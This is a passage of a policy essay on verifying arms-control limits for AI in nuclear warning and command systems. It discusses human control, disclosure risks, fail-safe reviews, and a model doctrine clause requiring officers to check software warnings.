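Under New START, a host could not easily remove warheads in the hours before an inspection, but an engineer can replace a program in minutes, copy it to another site or switch on a dormant function after the inspectors leave. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify two features that make a technology especially hard to limit, and machine learning has both. Its military and civilian versions look alike, which makes cheating harder to detect, and it runs through the whole military enterprise, so inspections reveal more.

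Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, who wrote *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* at an American national laboratory, see no equivalent of the neutron detector for AI. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has not produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept. They compare the problem to the one facing the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Biology is hard to verify because it has many private actors, research skills are widespread, and the same work can serve medicine or war. Software is even harder to verify because it changes faster and leaves less to measure.

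The best reply is to check what surrounds the program. If a doctrine requires an officer to review every alert, there must be a console, a shift roster and a training course for that officer. If it requires a physical gap between the warning computers and the launch network, an engineer can trace the cables. A state could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the program's files that changes if anyone alters them. It could later show an inspector that the files had not changed, without revealing their contents. Showing that those files were the ones running in the bunker would be much harder.

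Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armed forces use for AI, which is easier to measure than how the AI behaves. They suspect that computing power is a better guide to risk in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for research. The hypothesis seems doubtful for missile warning, where a small model could do great harm.

### Secrets that help an attacker

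Explaining how a warning centre works helps an enemy defeat it, and publishing the results of a test that exposed a weakness in its software would help even more.

One of Coe and Vaynman's remedies is a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides have to trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep the other side's spies out, and the experience in Iraq is not encouraging. Another remedy is better surveillance from a distance. Satellites made it possible to limit missiles in silos in 1972, but they cannot show which program a command centre is running. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) considers how newer technologies, including AI, may affect states' ability to monitor agreements. As the title implies, tools that detect cheating can also help states spy.

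A domestic inspector may be more practical. A legislative committee or audit office with security clearance can read all the code, which raises the chance of detection without revealing anything to a foreign enemy. The Arms Control Association wants military officials to report regularly on AI-assisted tools in nuclear operations, with independent audits of their practices. Rivals would find such an audit, like any declaration, less convincing if it came from a closed state.

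Governments that publish their rules but keep the technical settings secret still have to choose which facts to disclose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race in which states can move faster by accepting a higher risk of disaster. Disclosing capabilities can make such a race safer if one side is far ahead, but more dangerous if the rivals are nearly level. Governments can disclose a rule that an officer must check every warning without revealing who is ahead.

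### "Human control" without a shared meaning

Even with perfect access, states would have trouble verifying human control, because they have not agreed on what the term means. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note that some governments may take it to mean that a person must approve each step, and others that a person can intervene. For conventional weapons, the United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain thinks human involvement should vary with the circumstances, and Russia rejects discussion of its forms and degrees.

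There is more agreement on nuclear weapons, but some of it may be temporary. The head of Russia's missile forces has called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", because the technology is not yet well enough understood. That objection may no longer hold if the technology improves.

Some non-nuclear states dislike the principle for another reason, SIPRI reports: their officials feared that a promise of human control might make a human decision to start a nuclear war look legitimate. Their objection led the United States to drop the sentence on nuclear weapons from its 2023 political declaration on military AI. The worry is understandable, but a text could avoid the problem by adding that human control does not make nuclear use lawful or acceptable.

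The best way round the dispute is to leave the general term undefined and list what a person must be able to do. The list could draw on talks on autonomous weapons, where states wanted operators to have enough information, to exercise judgement and to be able to interrupt a system. For a missile-warning officer, this could mean access to the original sensor data, time to read them and authority to reject the software's conclusion.

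A long list of banned technologies would be a mistake. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that efforts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technology. A ban on "neural networks" in warning centres might fail to cover whatever technology replaces them. A rule can define the officer's duties exactly while describing the software broadly.

### Nuclear and conventional systems that overlap

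Many of the systems that could start a nuclear crisis have conventional military uses. A state that disclosed how its AI identifies missiles might also reveal how it finds aircraft or ships. This makes openness riskier, as Vaynman and Volpe's argument would suggest.

The overlap also limits what a promise about nuclear command can achieve. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting of May 2025 the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time for any careful procedure for checking software. In May 2024 a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors that identify targets quickly, photographed an American naval base in Virginia. If China or the United States made a promise about launch authority, the other would still not know what targets that country's satellites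 were looking for.

SIPRI's researchers think states could regulate dangerous behaviour when they can't agree to limit capabilities. They cite the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 Soviet–American agreement on dangerous military activities, which covered harmful interference with the other side's command networks. A modern version could require uncrewed vehicles to keep a set distance from missile submarines, or bar autonomous programs from entering warning networks. Navies could detect some breaches without inspecting anyone's code. The proposal is weakest against surveillance from space, because satellites don't need to approach what they observe.

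A rule on warning and advice could apply to any program whose output reaches a leader deciding on nuclear use, including a conventional intelligence system. The owner would not have to open the whole system to anyone, but the owner's officers would have to check its output.

According to Jiang (2026), Beijing thinks the unilateralism of certain countries does more than technology itself to make the world less secure. A check on warning software would not address China's complaints about missile defence, but Beijing might still accept one because it would not have to concede anything on those complaints.

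### Companies that build the technology

Private companies develop most advanced AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, find that even the United States has struggled to control military innovation by private experts. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design rules. For example, a diplomat could promise that warning software will not change without a new test, then learn that a supplier updates its model every month.

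Private involvement also has an advantage, because governments can refer to the partly public testing standards that Perry World House points to. As a customer, a defence ministry can also refuse automatic updates, demand a fixed version and require the supplier to cooperate with auditors. This should be easier for a system in a warning centre than for an office chatbot.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control, because diplomats cannot draft limits on a capability that nobody has defined. Researchers could develop ways to share selected parts of a system, such as its code, training data or logs, without disclosing the rest. They could also study how rivals' systems might cooperate, and measure whether people are losing influence over military decisions. Fujimoto and Benz point to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War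 discussed nuclear weapons, and to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model for assessing evidence.

*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes an April 2026 meeting in California of more than 100 experts, including people from the AI industry. The meeting began an "Asilomar Process" to develop safeguards against nuclear and biological risks from AI.

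AI researchers are most obviously useful for designing tests. Unlike most diplomats, they know how to find out whether a model changes its advice when someone rewords the question. But they know much less about what a warning officer does on shift, and those with the best access to advanced models often work for companies that want to sell those models. They should probably write the tests with officers and arms control specialists, and let governments decide what level of risk is acceptable.

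### The opacity trap

States also put off rules on new technologies to keep their options open. Canfil's 2026 article on this problem, which Perry World House cites, calls it "the opacity trap". His earlier paper, *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019), makes a related argument about why arms control usually deals with weapons that at least one side already has. A state that leads in a technology keeps its work secret so that others can't copy it, but because its rivals are secretive too, it struggles to see how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is emerging or already in service, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win.

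Canfil formalises this with a model of states learning about one another's progress, and supports it with data on agreements since 1850 and case studies of weather weapons and launch systems on the deep seabed. Early limits appeal mainly to a state that has unusual foresight and expects its lead to be short. A government that expects its lead in AI for nuclear forces to last 20 years has little reason to accept limits now, while one that expects a rival to catch up in three might want to settle the rules before that happens.

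A common argument for waiting is that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. Perry World House replies that armed forces adopt technology slowly because they need time to change their training, doctrine and routines. On this view, agreements reached now would cover capabilities that "remain in flux for years rather than months".

This is a good reply for warning centres and command aircraft, which can take a decade to replace. It is weaker for staff offices, where an intelligence analyst can start using an approved language model on the day it arrives, and its summaries may reach a commander that week. An agreement tied to the features of current models would therefore go out of date quickly in staff offices, even if it lasted well elsewhere. Slow adoption also gives negotiators a reason to hurry, because a check by an officer is much easier to design into a new command system than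 to add once the system is in service.

### Measures that need few or no inspectors

Su and colleagues conclude that states should pair general principles with practical steps at home. Several of these steps would reveal little to a rival, but they may not reassure anyone.

The simplest proposal is for states to publish their doctrine. SIPRI proposes that nuclear-armed states issue national declarations on how they will integrate AI, possibly with the backing of the UN Security Council. That backing would add some political weight, but any of the five permanent members could veto it, and states could issue their first declarations without waiting for the Council.

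The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, is sceptical of any such deal with China, arguing that Beijing favours international arms control on AI because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage. That is a serious objection to limits on tracking submarines, because the side that complied could lose part of its deterrent. It is a much less serious objection to a duty to check warnings. If the United States kept that rule and China secretly broke it, American officers would still be better protected against their own software's mistakes, and China would mainly have raised its own risk of acting on a false alarm.

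States could go a little further by exchanging testing standards, sharing their test methods while keeping the test material and results secret. SIPRI suggests borrowing the approach of the European Union's AI law, which places stricter duties on suppliers of riskier systems. A program that sorts maintenance records would then need less testing than one that assesses an attack. Each rival would benefit if the other tested its systems well, because a software error on one side could kill people on the other. The main danger is that a detailed standard would show an attacker which failures the testers never looked for.

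Notifications help only if their content is safe to share, as a report of a lost drone usually is. Announcing when new warning software enters service would be less wise, because an attacker would then know when officers are least familiar with the system. SIPRI thinks hotlines for AI-related incidents could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. The American–Chinese incident channel is a rough model, but it still needs a definition of an incident.

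### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a state's own search for weaknesses that could lead to unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. *Guarding the unthinkable* (European Leadership Network, 2025) explains that "fail-safe" means the rest of the system should prevent a failed component from causing a nuclear explosion. Familiar safeguards include coded locks on weapons and the rule that no one person can launch them. In a review that covered AI, the state could examine what happens if a model omits a report, if an enemy corrupts its training data, or if officers must continue without the model.

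NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* stresses that states can conduct fail-safe reviews without negotiating with one another. The United States completed one in 2024, after Congress required the defense secretary to commission an independent study. In February 2026 the European Leadership Network (2026) published a statement calling on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards. According to its *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, the network and a partner organisation in Asia have also held workshops on the subject with non-governmental groups in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain.

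On 9 and 10 November 2026, former American officials and Chinese experts met in Beijing for their third dialogue on such reviews. NTI reports that they worked on a set of principles and compared views on the new nuclear risks that AI might create. They took part in a personal capacity, so the meeting bound neither government.

Reviews suit secretive governments unusually well because the people who find a weakness can repair it without showing it to foreigners. But rivals cannot tell from a secret review whether the reviewers were competent or whether anybody acted on their advice. A government could publish the date, the questions and the names of the institutions involved, but keep the findings secret. Rivals would learn a little from that, and they would notice if a promised review never took place.

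A fail-safe review can also recommend the wrong remedy. SIPRI's researchers suggest that an emergency shutdown, similar to one that AI companies discussed in Seoul in 2024, might prevent unintended use of force. This could work well in a delivery system, but in a warning system, an enemy who learned how to trigger the shutdown could disable the system just before attacking.

### Bans on particular functions

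Su and colleagues also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They think the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry nuclear weapons, so that states could not evade it by calling a system conventional. Experts do not believe any state operates such a weapon yet, so the temptation to cheat should be low.

The temptation is not low for every state. Russia has spent years developing Poseidon and would have to give it up or argue about the definition. An inspector might have to establish both whether a dual-use drone can carry a nuclear warhead and how much it can do without an operator. The ban would also not cover AI used for warning and advice. It could be a useful separate agreement, but it would not replace a rule for officers.

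### A model doctrine clause

NTI (2025) reports concern among its scientific advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough for nuclear security. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn human control into operational safeguards. A government could start with its own doctrine. The clause below is an illustration that no state has proposed.

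> Only a person with legal authority may order the use of nuclear weapons, and only after the event that prompts the order. Software may not give the order or raise the alert level of nuclear forces. Before a warning of attack reaches that person, a trained officer must compare any software assessment with the original data from at least two kinds of sensor and report any disagreement. The display must list the reports that the software left out. If the officer has no time for this check, the warning must carry the label "unchecked". These rules apply to all software that contributes to a warning, a recommendation or an order, whichever service owns it and however it works. The armed forces will test officers and software together before first use and after every significant change. They will publish the dates and scope of these tests each year.

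| Rule | What it permits | What it forbids | What a rival could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human order | Software that encrypts and carries an order or steers a missile | A launch system that leaders switch on before an attack | Whether a hidden automatic mode exists |
| 2. Checked warning | Machine learning that detects launches and writes summaries | A warning that goes forward as checked when the officer saw only a summary | Whether the officer read the data carefully |
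| 3. All software | Use of conventional intelligence in a nuclear crisis | An exemption for programs outside the nuclear forces | Which programs influenced a particular warning |
| 4. Tests | Secrecy about results and technical settings | An important update without a new test | Whether the tests were realistic |

Perimeter reportedly has two modes. In the first, officers in a bunker can order retaliation after nuclear explosions, which Rule 1 would allow if Russian law gave them the authority. Rule 1 would not allow leaders to switch on the second, automatic mode beforehand, because they would then be giving the order before the attack. A British submarine captain acting on a prime minister's letter would also comply with the rule, as long as the captain had legal authority to make the final decision.

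The "unchecked" label in rule 2 is a compromise that lets the leader receive a warning before it is confirmed and know that it is unconfirmed. Without the label, an enemy might delay every warning by blinding one kind of sensor, and a country with seven minutes' notice might reject the clause altogether. But the leader may still act on an unchecked warning, so the clause does not end launch on warning.

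A rival could not fully verify any of the four rules, though some would leave more evidence than others. Rule 2 would leave evidence in training courses, staffing and console specifications. Rule 4 would produce a public list every year, and a missing entry would raise questions. A secret automatic mode might leave almost no trace, so a rival's confidence in rule 1 would depend mostly on spies, defectors and the host state having no strong reason to cheat.

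The clause does not cover the surveillance of submarines or mobile missiles. It requires someone to test the software but does nothing else to establish whether the software gives good advice.

The phrase "significant change" is the most likely to cause trouble. A supplier might describe retraining a model as routine maintenance, and an officer in a hurry might agree. A stricter version could require a new test after any retraining or edit to the model's standing instructions. The armed forces would then have to decide what to do when a security repair is urgent but the test takes three weeks.
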